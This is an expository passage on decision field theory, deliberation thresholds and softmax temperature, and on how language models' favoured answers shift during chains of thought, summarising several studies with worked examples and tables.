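Competing with a clearly worse option can raise an option's preference, because a negative preference multiplied by a negative link is positive. Suppose a shop sells laptops A and B and adds D, which resembles A but is clearly worse. On average, A and B each gain 1 per step and D loses 2. With a memory of 0.9 and no competition, A and B both settle at an average preference of 10. If A and D compete with a strength of −0.05, A settles at 26.7, B stays at 10 and D falls to −33.3. At those levels, D's negative preference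 adds about 1.7 to A's at each step.

Experiments with people have found this attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes people choose a similar but better one more often. No mixture of rankings can produce it, so decision field theory is one possible explanation for the Apple Watch results of Chang and colleagues. Their test shows only that a mixture of rankings can't explain the results, so it doesn't support decision field theory over other possible explanations.

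### Stopping at a fixed time or at a threshold

A stopping rule determines when the decision maker chooses. Under a fixed-time rule, it deliberates until a deadline and then chooses the option with the highest preference. Under a threshold rule, it deliberates until one option's preference reaches a set level and then chooses that option. The two rules can lead to different choices in the same run. Roe and colleagues plot a run in which B leads at a deadline of 150 steps, but A is the first to reach the threshold, at step 430.

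A choice between two options, A and B, shows how the deadline matters. If the two preferences start equal in size and opposite in sign, they stay that way, so both can be described by $x$, A's preference minus B's. In this example, $x$ starts at −1, a bias towards B, perhaps because B is the default. At each step, $x$ keeps 0.9 of its value and changes by a random amount with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.5. The random amounts have about this mean and standard deviation if attention falls 60% of the time on an attribute that raises $x$ by 0.5 and 40% of the time on one that lowers it by 0.5.

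Let $m(t)$ be the mean of $x$ after $t$ steps. Then $m(t+1) = 0.9\,m(t) + 0.1$, and subtracting 1 from both sides gives

$$m(t+1) - 1 = 0.9\,\big(m(t) - 1\big)$$

The distance between the mean and 1 starts at 2 and shrinks by a tenth at each step, so

$$m(t) = 1 - 2\,(0.9^t)$$

| Step | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead of A over B | −1 | −0.80 | −0.46 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

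The average lead switches from B to A at step 7, so a deadline at step 5 would favour B and a deadline at step 20 would favour A. The decision maker's values are the same at both times, and only the amount of remaining starting bias differs. Individual runs can cross zero earlier, later or several times, and the share of runs that favour A at each step depends on the variance as well as the mean.

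Memory loss both helps and hinders A here. It shrinks the bias towards B, so A moves ahead on average at step 7, whereas with perfect memory A would only draw level at step 10. But it also shrinks A's gains, so A's average lead never exceeds 1. A would therefore need an unusually long run of favourable comparisons to reach a threshold of 3.

The favourite can also change without any starting bias if attention stays on one attribute for a while before moving to another. Busemeyer and Diederich describe a version in which attention starts on the most important attribute and has a fixed probability of switching at each step. Suppose A is slightly better on that attribute and B is much better on the other. With a low threshold, the decision maker usually chooses A before considering the second attribute. With a high threshold, there is time to consider both, and B's larger advantage can outweigh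 A's. Experiments have found such reversals in people under time pressure.

### How a threshold can change the ranking

Busemeyer and Diederich calculated the choice probabilities for the three laptops under two thresholds. They assumed perfect memory and no competition between options, started every preference at zero, and gave each option independent noise besides the random attention.

| Options offered | Chosen option | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2.5 |
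|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | A | 58% | 69% |
| | C | 42% | 31% |
| A, B and C | A | 31% | 37% |
| | B | 29% | 34% |
| | C | 40% | 29% |

When all three options are available, the low threshold gives the ranking C, A, B, and the higher threshold gives A, B, C. The values and attention probabilities are the same in both columns.

C does well at the low threshold because no other option is similar to it. Preference for A and B rises together when attention is on quality, so they split the choices based on quality, while C gets nearly all of those based on price. Busemeyer and Diederich give the same explanation, saying that B takes more choices from A than from C. Preference for C also moves further at each step, by 3.95 compared with about 2 for the others, so it often reaches a low threshold by chance.

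At the higher threshold, the average values matter more because deliberation lasts about six times as long, with the mean rising from 1.05 to 6.43 units. Average gains grow in proportion to time, so they also become about six times larger, but random swings grow with the square root of time and become only about 2.5 times larger. The ranking then follows the average values of 3.40, 3.38 and 2.60, and A and B remain close because their values are nearly equal.

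These results also show that pairwise comparisons can fail to predict choices among three options. At the low threshold, A beats C when only those two are offered, but C beats A when B is added. Under Bradley–Terry and its extension, Plackett–Luce, adding B would not change the ratio of A's choice probability to C's. If an AI system behaved like this example, a researcher who asked about pairs would rank A above C, but a user who offered all three laptops would get C more often than A.

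### Thresholds and temperature

With two options and perfect memory, a simple formula gives the effect of the threshold. Let the preference difference $x$ drift upwards at an average rate $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$ per unit of time. A wins if $x$ reaches $\theta$ before it reaches $-\theta$. Such a process is called a diffusion when its steps are very small and frequent.

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that A wins from the current position $x$. This probability already takes every possible future into account, so its expected change over the next instant is zero. The drift contributes $\mu h'(x)$ to that change and the noise contributes $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 h''(x)$, which gives

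$$\mu\,h'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,h''(x) = 0$$

Every solution is a constant plus a multiple of $e^{-2\mu x/\sigma^2}$. A has certainly won at $\theta$ and certainly lost at $-\theta$, so $h(\theta) = 1$ and $h(-\theta) = 0$. These two conditions fix the constants:

$$h(x) = \frac{1 - e^{-2\mu(x+\theta)/\sigma^2}}{1 - e^{-4\mu\theta/\sigma^2}}$$

If deliberation starts at zero, the denominator is the numerator multiplied by $1 + e^{-2\mu\theta/\sigma^2}$, so

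$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\mu\theta/\sigma^2}}$$

This is the softmax formula for two options whose logits differ by $\mu$, at a temperature of

$$T = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\theta}$$

Doubling the threshold therefore has the same effect on the choice probability as halving the temperature. The table uses the average gain and noise from the two-option example, but assumes perfect memory and no starting bias. The mean decision time is $(\theta/\mu)\tanh(\mu\theta/\sigma^2)$.

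| Threshold | Equivalent temperature | A wins | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 69% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 83% | 13.3 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 96% | 36.9 |

These figures are approximate when the process takes larger steps, because preference can then overshoot the threshold. The formula closely fits the choices between A and C that Busemeyer and Diederich calculated. The odds of choosing A are 1.374 at a threshold of 1, and raising that number to the power of 2.5 gives 2.21, the odds at a threshold of 2.5.

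Unlike a lower temperature, a higher threshold lengthens deliberation. It uses the time efficiently, however, because deliberation stops early when one option is clearly ahead and continues when the options are close. If the same diffusion instead stops at a fixed deadline $t$, A leads with probability $\Phi(\mu\sqrt{t}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A deadline of 13.3 gives A 77% of choices, compared with 83% for a threshold that takes 13.3 on average.

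Raising the threshold no longer acts like lowering the temperature if deliberation starts with a bias. With the same average gain and noise but a starting value of −1, A wins 36% of the time at a threshold of 1.5, because the value needs to move only 0.5 to reach B's threshold. At a threshold of 3, A wins 80% of the time. Lowering the temperature in a single softmax draw could not change which option wins more often, or reorder the three laptops as the higher threshold did.

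The formula also explains how decision field theory violates strong stochastic transitivity. When two options are similar, shifts in attention move both in the same direction, so their difference has little noise. Suppose A and B are similar and C is different. The drift is 0.2 for A against B and for B against C, and 0.4 for A against C. The variance is 0.2 for A against B and 1 for the other two pairs. At a threshold of 1, A beats B 88% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C only 69% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 88% of the time.

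Similarity between options could therefore explain some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues found, without assuming several rankings. However, Busemeyer and Diederich point out that their theory always satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, so it cannot produce circles among majority choices, such as the one in GPT-OSS 20B's answers to the Moral Machine. The theory could produce such a circle only if the values, the attention probabilities or the starting bias changed from pair to pair.

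### Many options and a falling temperature

Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2021), in *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*, describe deliberation among any number of options directly in terms of a temperature that changes with time. The probability of choosing option $a$ from a set $A$ after deliberating for time $t$ is

$$p_t(a, A) = \frac{e^{u(a)/\lambda(t) + \alpha(a)}}{\sum_{b \in A} e^{u(b)/\lambda(t) + \alpha(b)}}$$

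Here $u(a)$ is the option's value, $\alpha(a)$ is an initial bias towards it, and $\lambda(t)$ is the noise that remains after time $t$. The noise is infinite at time zero, so only the bias affects the choice. If the noise falls towards zero as deliberation continues, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. Without the bias terms, this is an ordinary softmax with temperature $\lambda(t)$, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call it a multinomial logit process.

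For example, suppose A, B and C have values of 1, 0.5 and 0, C has an initial bias of 2, and $\lambda(t) = 10/t$.

| Time | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| 10 | 23% | 14% | 63% |
| 20 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 40 | 79% | 11% | 11% |

C starts as the clear favourite, ties with A at time 20 and then falls behind. The reversal comes from a fading bias, as it did with the preference difference that started at −1. Without that bias, the ranking would be A, B, C from the start and only the percentages would change.

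The model makes two strong predictions. For any two options, the logarithm of the odds is

$$\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{\lambda(t)} + \alpha(a) - \alpha(b)$$

If noise falls steadily, the odds between two options move in only one direction, so their order can reverse at most once. A system whose choice probabilities favoured A after brief deliberation, B after more and A again after still more would contradict the model. The odds between two options also do not depend on what else is available, so the model cannot reproduce the laptop example, where adding B moved C ahead of A.

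Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also propose a procedure that could produce these probabilities. The decision maker holds one option as the current favourite, draws a challenger at random and compares the two with a threshold diffusion. The winner becomes the favourite, and the process repeats until time runs out. They set the noise variance to 2, so with threshold $\beta$ and values $v$ the threshold formula becomes

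$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{\beta v(a)}}{e^{\beta v(a)} + e^{\beta v(b)}}$$

After many comparisons, each option is the favourite with probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, which is a softmax at temperature $1/\beta$. To see why, suppose the probabilities already have that form. The rate at which $a$ replaces $b$ is then proportional to $e^{\beta v(b)}$ times the formula above, and swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves this product unchanged. Replacements in the two directions therefore cancel out if $a$ is as likely to challenge $b$ as $b$ is to challenge $a$. A short deadline allows few comparisons, so the result also depends on which option the decision maker considered first.

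*Multialternative Neural Decision Processes* (Baldassi, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2020) extends the procedure to other kinds of comparison, including diffusions with memory loss. It shows that the long-run share of each option does not depend on how the search moves among the options if, for any three options A, B and C, the favourite is as likely to change from A to B to C and back to A as it is to go round in the opposite direction. When the current favourite has no built-in advantage, this condition is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry model, which implies strong transitivity. The violations of strong transitivity that Chawla and colleagues measured are therefore evidence against this version of the procedure as a description of the language models they tested.

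Close comparisons take longer than easy ones, so an option with many close rivals spends more time as the favourite. Under a strict deadline, this makes it more likely to be the favourite when time runs out. Baldassi and colleagues conjecture a formula that weights each option by how long its comparisons take, and their early simulations support it.

### Uses in artificial agents

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, used decision field theory to choose each move of an agent crossing a grid. The agent loses 4 points for each move to a neighbouring square, or slightly more if the move is diagonal, and 50 for breaking a constraint. It earns 10 for reaching the goal. Constraints apply to certain squares, colours and directions, and the agent has to infer them from example paths. One move in ten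 fails and sends the agent in a random direction.

The agent has two policies, one that ignores the constraints and one that takes them into account. Each policy assigns a probability to every possible move. Glazier and colleagues treat the moves as options and the policies as attributes, and these probabilities form the matrix $M$. Before each move, attention switches at random between the policies, and preferences build up until the agent picks a move.

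The agent using decision field theory took shorter paths, broke fewer constraints and received lower penalties than an agent that averages the two policies' probabilities and draws a move from the result. The comparison covered 100 random grids and a range of weights for the two policies.

Decision field theory can provably produce some choices that averaging two policies cannot. Suppose one policy gives three moves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the other gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Whatever the weights, the middle move averages 1/3, and at least one of the other moves averages 1/3 or more. Averaging therefore can never make the middle move, which is the compromise, the single most likely choice. Decision field theory can, and people often favour compromises.

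Decision field theory may perform better on the grids simply because its choices are less random. The averaging agent draws each move at random, so it sometimes picks a poor one. The decision field theory agent adds up many comparisons and then takes the leading move, which removes much of that randomness. When one policy has all the weight, the averaging agent still draws from that policy's probabilities, while the decision field theory agent always takes the policy's best move. Testing an averaging agent at a lower temperature would show how much of the advantage comes from less noise.

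*Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) used decision field theory as the slow part of a system for similar grids. A fast part proposes a move based on past experience, and a controller decides whether to accept it or spend time on the slow part. In tests on ten grids with 1,000 paths each, the system mostly used the slow part at first, then used the fast part more often after about 450 paths. The combined system earned more reward and took less time than either part alone.

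Both papers describe their agents as human-like, but neither compared them with people. The example paths in the first study came from an optimal policy in a simulated world. The second study's standard for human-like behaviour was a set of paths generated by decision field theory, which is also part of the combined system, so some resemblance is to be expected. The studies show that the theory is a workable way to trade off goals in software, but they do not test whether it describes how existing AI systems make choices.

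### What choices alone cannot reveal

Choice data may not contain enough information to recover the parameters of decision field theory. Szép, van Cranenburgh and Chorus (2022), in *Decision Field Theory*, identify four cases in which the theory is equivalent to a probit (or Thurstonian) model: deliberation lasts a single step, there is no memory loss, there are only two options, or the options are different enough that they effectively do not compete. The errors in the probit model may be correlated, and their size depends on the options available.

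In the case without competition, they found that the parameters for memory and deliberation time cannot be recovered from final choices. For example, suppose each step adds $\mu$ to a preference difference on average, with standard deviation $\sigma$. With perfect memory, the mean after 9 steps is $9\mu$ and the standard deviation is $3\sigma$, so their ratio is $3\mu/\sigma$. With a memory of 0.8 and unlimited time, the mean settles at $5\mu$ and the standard deviation at $1.67\sigma$, which gives the same ratio. If the noise is normal and every option starts level, the two processes produce identical choice probabilities, so final choices alone cannot distinguish them.

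With only two options, memory and competition are also impossible to separate. The difference in the earlier example kept 0.9 of its value at each step. A memory of 0.9 with no competition would produce this, and so would a memory of 0.85 with competition of −0.05.

The theory can also be too flexible to test on a single set of options. Glazier and colleagues prove that it can reproduce any choice probabilities for such a set if it has as many attributes as options. In their proof, each option is best on one attribute, attention falls on that attribute as often as the option is chosen, and deliberation stops after one step. Because one step is enough, a perfect fit to choices from one set is not evidence that preference built up gradually.

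Varying the deliberation time is a better test, because the same parameters have to predict the choices at every deadline. In the memory example, extending the deadline from 9 to 36 steps doubles the ratio of mean to standard deviation if memory is perfect, but barely changes it if memory is 0.8. Busemeyer and Diederich similarly suggest fitting the parameters to one kind of data, such as choices between pairs, and using them to predict another, such as choices among three options or decision times.

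Measured decision times give mixed evidence for these models. In *An integrated choice and response time decision field theory model*, Hancock, Hess and colleagues linked the number of deliberation steps to how long people took to choose in three datasets. People who took longer on average made more consistent choices, as the theory predicts. But each person's quick decisions were typically more consistent than their slow ones, probably because easy choices take less time. The estimated number of steps was only weakly related to response time. Hancock and colleagues found that the time parameter worked much like the scale parameter in a logit model, which sets the amount of noise, and urge caution in interpreting it.

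### Applying the models to language models

A chain of thought resembles this kind of deliberation. Moving from a sentence about price to one about quality is like a shift of attention, and the text so far acts as memory. A limit on reasoning tokens is like a fixed deadline, and a model that ends its reasoning on its own may be applying something like a threshold.

These similarities are only an analogy until someone fits a deliberation model to a language model's choices and tests it on new choices. The grid agents don't provide that evidence because their designers programmed the theory into them. Hancock and colleagues don't provide it either, because they fitted the theory to people's choices. Chain-of-thought length alone is also a poor measure of deliberation time. If harder questions lead to longer chains, long chains may go with less consistent answers even when extra reasoning makes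 the answers to any given question more consistent.

The analogy is weakest for attention and memory. The simple version of decision field theory draws each shift of attention independently, but a language model computes each sentence from everything before it. If the text already favours laptop A, the next sentence may be more likely to mention A's strengths, so preference may affect attention as well as result from it. A language model can also use any earlier sentence still in its context, and there is no reason to expect the influence of old sentences to fade by a fixed percentage at each step.

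One part of the test is easier with language models than with people, because a researcher can stop a chain of thought at a chosen point and sample the answer many times, while a person who has deliberated for ten seconds cannot return to the same state and choose again. Doing this at several deadlines gives the choice probabilities needed to separate the effects of memory from those of time. A fair test would fit decision field theory to the probabilities at some deadlines, use it to predict the rest, and check whether it does better than a softmax whose temperature falls with time. It should also include sets of three options in which two are nearly identical, because the two models make different predictions there.

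## How the favoured option changes during a chain of thought

A researcher can measure which option a model favours partway through a chain of thought by stopping the reasoning there and forcing an answer, or by sampling many continuations from that point and counting how many end with each option. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that the two results can differ, and that the difference predicts how further reasoning will affect the answer.

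### Two measurements at the same point

Suppose a model compares laptops A and B and always discusses A's strengths before B's. Halfway through, the text contains only praise for A, so if the model is forced to answer then, it picks A 90% of the time. If it continues, it also discusses B's strengths and chooses A in only half of its runs. The 90% figure applies to a user whose token limit cuts the reasoning off halfway, and the 50% figure to a user who lets the model finish.

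Zhou and colleagues describe two chains of thought that each have a 50% chance of ending with the correct answer. If the model had to answer immediately, it would be correct 75% of the time in one chain and 25% in the other. Stopping now would therefore raise accuracy by 25 percentage points in the first chain and lower it by 25 in the second, but we can't tell from the continuations alone which chain we are in. The same comparison works for choices with no correct answer if we track the probability of choosing option A.

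A forced answer also depends on how the researcher forces it. Zhou and colleagues end the model's reasoning, ask for a final answer and allow up to 48 tokens, taking the most likely token each time. They checked this method on 160 chains that had run out of tokens. Only 31% of the chains gave an answer without forcing, and among those, the forced and unforced answers were both right or both wrong in 86% of cases. Because a forced answer responds to a new prompt, it may differ from what the model would have written on its own.

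### Why an exact forecast has no predictable drift

Let $\Phi_t$ be the probability that a run will end in A, given the text up to step $t$. The next step could take several forms. If form $s$ has probability $P(s)$ and changes the forecast to $\Phi_{t+1}(s)$, then

$$\Phi_t = \sum_s P(s)\,\Phi_{t+1}(s)$$

The right-hand side is the average forecast one step later, so the expected change in the forecast is zero. A process with this property is called a martingale. For example, suppose A's forecast is 60% and there is a 25% chance that the next sentence praises A's battery, which would raise the forecast to 90%. If the next sentence doesn't praise the battery, the forecast must fall to 50% on average, because 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50% = 60%.

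The forced answer has no such constraint. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability that an answer forced at step $t$ is A. Its drift, $b_t$, is the average change that we should expect at the next step, given the text so far. When the reasoning ends, the forced answer and the final answer are the same, so the expected changes between now and then must add up to the gap between the two measurements:

$$\Phi_t - \pi_t = E\Big[\sum_{s \ge t} b_s \,\Big|\, \text{text up to } t\Big]$$

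In the laptop example, the forced answer's probability of being A will fall from 90% to 50% on average as the model writes about B. The forecast already allows for this fall, so it stays at 50% on average. A steady forecast is therefore no evidence that further reasoning will leave the forced answer unchanged.

A martingale can still make large jumps, but there is a limit on how many. Its changes at different steps are uncorrelated, and the forecast ends at 0 or 1. The squared changes over a whole chain therefore add up, on average, to

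$$\Phi_0(1-\Phi_0)$$

which is at most 0.25. A jump of 25 percentage points contributes 0.0625, so chains can average at most four jumps of that size or larger, however long they are.

These results hold only when the probabilities are exact and the settings stay fixed. Estimates from a few continuations also vary by chance, and changing the temperature or token limit partway through can shift the forecast.

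### Continuing from a correct answer

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. They generated chains of up to 4,096 tokens and forced an answer every 512 tokens on a separate branch, leaving the original chain unchanged. If a chain had a correct forced answer within its first 2,048 tokens, they sampled four continuations from the first such point. This gave 379 points, chosen regardless of how the original chains ended.

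Continuing the chain of thought reduced accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). At 348 points all four continuations kept the correct answer, and at 13 at least two lost it. The losses were concentrated in a few problems. At the 12 points where the original chain had ended with a wrong answer, new continuations kept the correct answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. Those 12 points, 3% of the total, accounted for nearly half of the losses.

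Four continuations from each point are too few to show that the 348 points had no risk of losing their correct answer. If a point had a 10% chance of losing its answer in each continuation, all four would still keep it 66% of the time. The 3.6-point figure also doesn't measure the overall effect of further reasoning, because every forced answer in this sample was correct. The sample therefore leaves out points with wrong answers, where continuing could only improve accuracy.

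At 90 of the points, the researchers also inserted a one-sentence false correction into the reasoning, which said the model had made an error and gave a wrong answer as the correct one. This reversed most of the answers forced immediately afterwards, with 64.4% matching the inserted answer and only 32.2% correct. When the model continued reasoning, it finished with the correct answer in 93.6% of runs, compared with 94.4% without the false correction.

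The forced answer may have largely repeated the last answer in the text, while continuing gave the model time to check it. A plot of forced answers alone would show the model switching away from its answer and back, although its final answer was very likely throughout. Checking may help less with choices such as which of two laptops is better, because a sentence that says laptop B is better may not conflict with anything, whereas a false statement about a sum conflicts with the working above it.

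### Changed answers and a changing group of chains

Studies of reasoning length often report accuracy among the chains still running after a given number of tokens. That figure can fall even if no chain changes its answer. Suppose 70 of 100 chains favour laptop A after 1,000 tokens, and 40 of those 70 then finish. Of the 60 still running, 30 favour A, so A's share has dropped from 70% to 50% only because the group has changed.

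Zhou and colleagues separate the two effects. Let $X(T)$ be 1 if the answer forced after $T$ tokens is correct and 0 otherwise, let $\tau$ be the length at which a chain ends, and let $M(T)$ be the average of $X(T)$ over chains still running. For a later point $T'$,

$$M(T') - M(T) = \underbrace{E[X(T') - X(T) \mid \tau \ge T']}_{\text{changed answers}} + \underbrace{E[X(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - E[X(T) \mid \tau \ge T]}_{\text{changed group}}$$

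The changed-answers term measures how answers change within the same chains from $T$ to $T'$. The changed-group term compares those chains at $T$ with all the chains running at $T$. The table shows some results between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy among running chains | Changed answers | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
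| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |

For the three DeepSeek models, accuracy among the chains still running fell even as individual chains improved, because chains with correct answers tended to finish early and leave the harder problems behind. Both effects had the same signs in all 11 combinations of model and setting tested. The evidence for improvement is weaker at greater lengths. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, changed answers raised accuracy by 7.9 points for the 1.5B model, but the confidence interval runs from −4.4 to +21.8.

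Stopping a chain of thought early can improve accuracy only slightly. Even an ideal rule that knew the correct answer and stopped each chain at its best checkpoint would have added 1.8 points for the 1.5B model and 2.5 for the 7B, though it would have used 39% fewer tokens.

Studies that compare rankings from long and short chains have the same problem, so they also need to follow each chain over time.

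### Finding the words that change the outcome

A checkpoint every 512 tokens is too coarse to show which words changed an answer. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that estimates the outcome at every token. They first generated a response by taking the most likely token at each step. At each position they then tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten, and sampled 30 completions after each one. They used a second language model to extract the final answers. Averaging over the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gave a distribution of final answers for each position in the original response. They then used a statistical model to look for positions where that distribution changed abruptly.

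In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an actress from her date of birth and a film. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia Sara" instead. From then on, nearly every completion ended with Mia Sara. Other changes happened at less obvious places, such as in an arithmetic problem where the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

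Across the seven tasks, the share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% for tracking a coin to 63% for joining the last letters of four names. It was 7% for writing short stories that had to finish with one of two given endings. The story task is the closest to a test of preference, because it has no correct answer.

The 7% probably makes the choice of ending look more settled than it is. The ending seldom changed along the most likely path, but Bigelow and colleagues estimated that a randomly sampled story had, on average, only a 27% chance of avoiding every token that would greatly change the outcome.

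The published formula may exaggerate some of the jumps. It weights each sampled completion by its probability, although likely completions already appear more often in a random sample, so a few very likely completions can dominate the result. Counting the outcomes equally would avoid this.

The method uses about a million tokens per response, so later work has looked for ways to find the important points with less compute. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a training method that branches a chain into several continuations and compares their results to determine whether a step helped. To choose where to branch, it adds a phrase such as "So the final answer is" at up to 16 line breaks in each chain and reads the probabilities of the first answer token. It then calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between successive readings and branches just before the largest shift.

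A common alternative is to branch where the model is most uncertain about the next token, as measured by entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, but the model may be uncertain only about the wording. Suppose the next word is "However", "But" or "Yet" with equal probability, and the model chooses laptop A in 60% of runs after each. The entropy is high, at 1.10, but the word has no effect on the choice. Now suppose the next word is "Battery" with probability 0.9 and "Warranty" with probability 0.1, and the model chooses A in 80% of runs after "Battery" and 10% after "Warranty". The entropy is only 0.33, yet the word accounts for 22% of the variance in the final choice.

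*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* compares two ways of choosing where to branch a chain of thought, by shifts in the forced answer or by entropy, on a competition mathematics problem with OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model. The researchers sampled 16 completions at each of 128 line breaks to estimate how the chance of a correct answer changed. They then placed ten branches by each method and added up the sizes of the changes at those points. The total was 1.56 for shifts in the forced answer and 0.44 for entropy. Six of the ten branches chosen by entropy were at points where every completion was already correct.

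That chain had eight changes of at least 25 percentage points, whereas exact forecasts would average at most four per chain. The chain may be unusual, but sampling error probably contributed. Two estimates of the same 50% probability, each based on 16 completions, differ by at least 25 points about one time in five.

The broader comparison is better evidence. In all eight combinations of model and benchmark, one of three methods based on shifts in the answer came first, ahead of entropy, fixed positions and a language model acting as judge, though trying three methods gave the approach more chances to win. The false corrections in Zhou and colleagues' experiment show how the approach could fail. A misleading sentence can reverse the forced answer while hardly changing the answers that the continuations reach, so a branch placed there would be wasted.

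### Does reasoning make choices steadier?

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked models to choose between two investments, each with an expected return $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, both in percent. They modelled the gap between the logits for A and B as

$$z_A - z_B = \alpha + \kappa\,(V_A - V_B), \qquad V = \mu - \beta(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)$$

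Here $V$ is an investment's value and $\beta$ measures how much the model dislikes risk. The scale $\kappa$ sets how strongly a difference in value affects the choice, so a larger $\kappa$ means less noise. The term $\alpha$ is a bonus for the option listed first, or a penalty if $\alpha$ is negative.

Most of their experiments allowed only a one-letter answer. In an additional test, they asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table compares the estimates. The last two columns show $\alpha/\kappa$, the difference in value that would cancel out the position effect, roughly in percentage points of expected return.

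| Model | $\kappa$, direct | $\kappa$, reasoning | $\alpha$, direct | $\alpha$, reasoning | $\alpha/\kappa$, direct | $\alpha/\kappa$, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.260 | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.311 | 0.608 | 0.31 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

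With reasoning, noise fell in all four models, though only slightly in Gemma. Position bias grew in three of them and changed direction in Qwen. The estimates for Llama imply that it would pick the first of two identical investments 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% with it. The ratio $\alpha/\kappa$ also grew in absolute value in every model, so position mattered more relative to the investments themselves.

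Qwen's change of direction may have little to do with reasoning. When Buchanan and Foster drew the pairs of investments at random, Qwen's $\alpha$ averaged about −0.99 even without reasoning. The estimates for the other three models changed little with the choice of pairs, so the evidence that their bias grew is more convincing.

The fall in noise should also be interpreted cautiously, because estimating $\kappa$ from the logits of the answer letter leaves out the variation between chains of thought.

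As with GPT-4o's choices, position matters most when the options are close in value. In the tests of seven open-weight models without reasoning, position never determined the choice when one investment had both a higher return and a lower risk. It determined 14% of choices that traded return against risk and 42% of choices between investments of equal estimated value. Buchanan and Foster do not give this breakdown for choices with reasoning, so the larger bias there could affect many more choices or mostly the same close ones.

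Reasoning also changed the models' attitude to risk, which can change their ranking of options as well as the noise around it. $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral, but rose for Gemma and Qwen. Ignoring position effects, the estimates imply that Llama and Ministral would favour a safe investment (5% return, 10% standard deviation) over a risky one (12% return, 30% standard deviation) when they answer directly, but would favour the risky one when they reason first.

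### Early commitment and a preference for later answers

The favoured option can stay the same through a chain of thought because the model settles on an answer early and then justifies it. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, call this hypothesis lock-in. In their theory, the first few tokens fix a hypothesis, and the rest of the chain makes the model more confident without making the answer more likely to be right.

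The paper's evidence is thin. It comes from 47 trick questions, and only Llama 3.1 8B answered them at several reasoning lengths. The paper reports that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 25 percentage points at every length, but also reports calibration errors of 10 points or less. These figures cannot both be right, because calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Also, if the answer were strictly locked in after the first few tokens, all continuations sampled from that point would end with the same answer. In the actress example, continuations sampled 33 tokens into the response still ended with different answers.

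Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, asked models for a direct answer and, separately, for an answer with full reasoning. Among the questions Qwen3-8B got wrong when answering directly, it reached the same wrong answer with reasoning in 26% of cases on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, and in 62% on MuSR, which asks about short narratives. The figures for the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B were similar, at 32% and 59%.

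These figures show that errors often persist, but not that an early answer causes the later one. A model that misunderstands a question could give the same wrong answer with or without reasoning. The experiment with false corrections tests causation more directly, because the researchers inserted the early answer themselves. Few continuations kept that answer, which is evidence that models don't strongly commit to whatever answer appears in the text, at least in mathematics.

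Shen and Yao also studied cases where an answer from partway through Qwen3-8B's reasoning differed from its final one. They asked the same model to choose between the two, with the labels removed and the order balanced. It chose the final answer 97.7% of the time on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was correct, the model chose it in none of the MuSR cases and 6.7% of the MMLU-Pro cases.

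The model chose the later answer more often than its accuracy justified. The reported accuracies imply that, when exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the later one in about 47% of cases on MuSR and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Shen and Yao conclude that the model favours the outcome of longer reasoning. It may instead favour the answer it would reach if it solved the problem again, which would usually be the final one. They could test this by giving both answers explanations of equal length. Under either explanation, asking a model to choose between its earlier and later answers is a poor way to judge whether the change was an improvement.

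### Comparison with accumulation models

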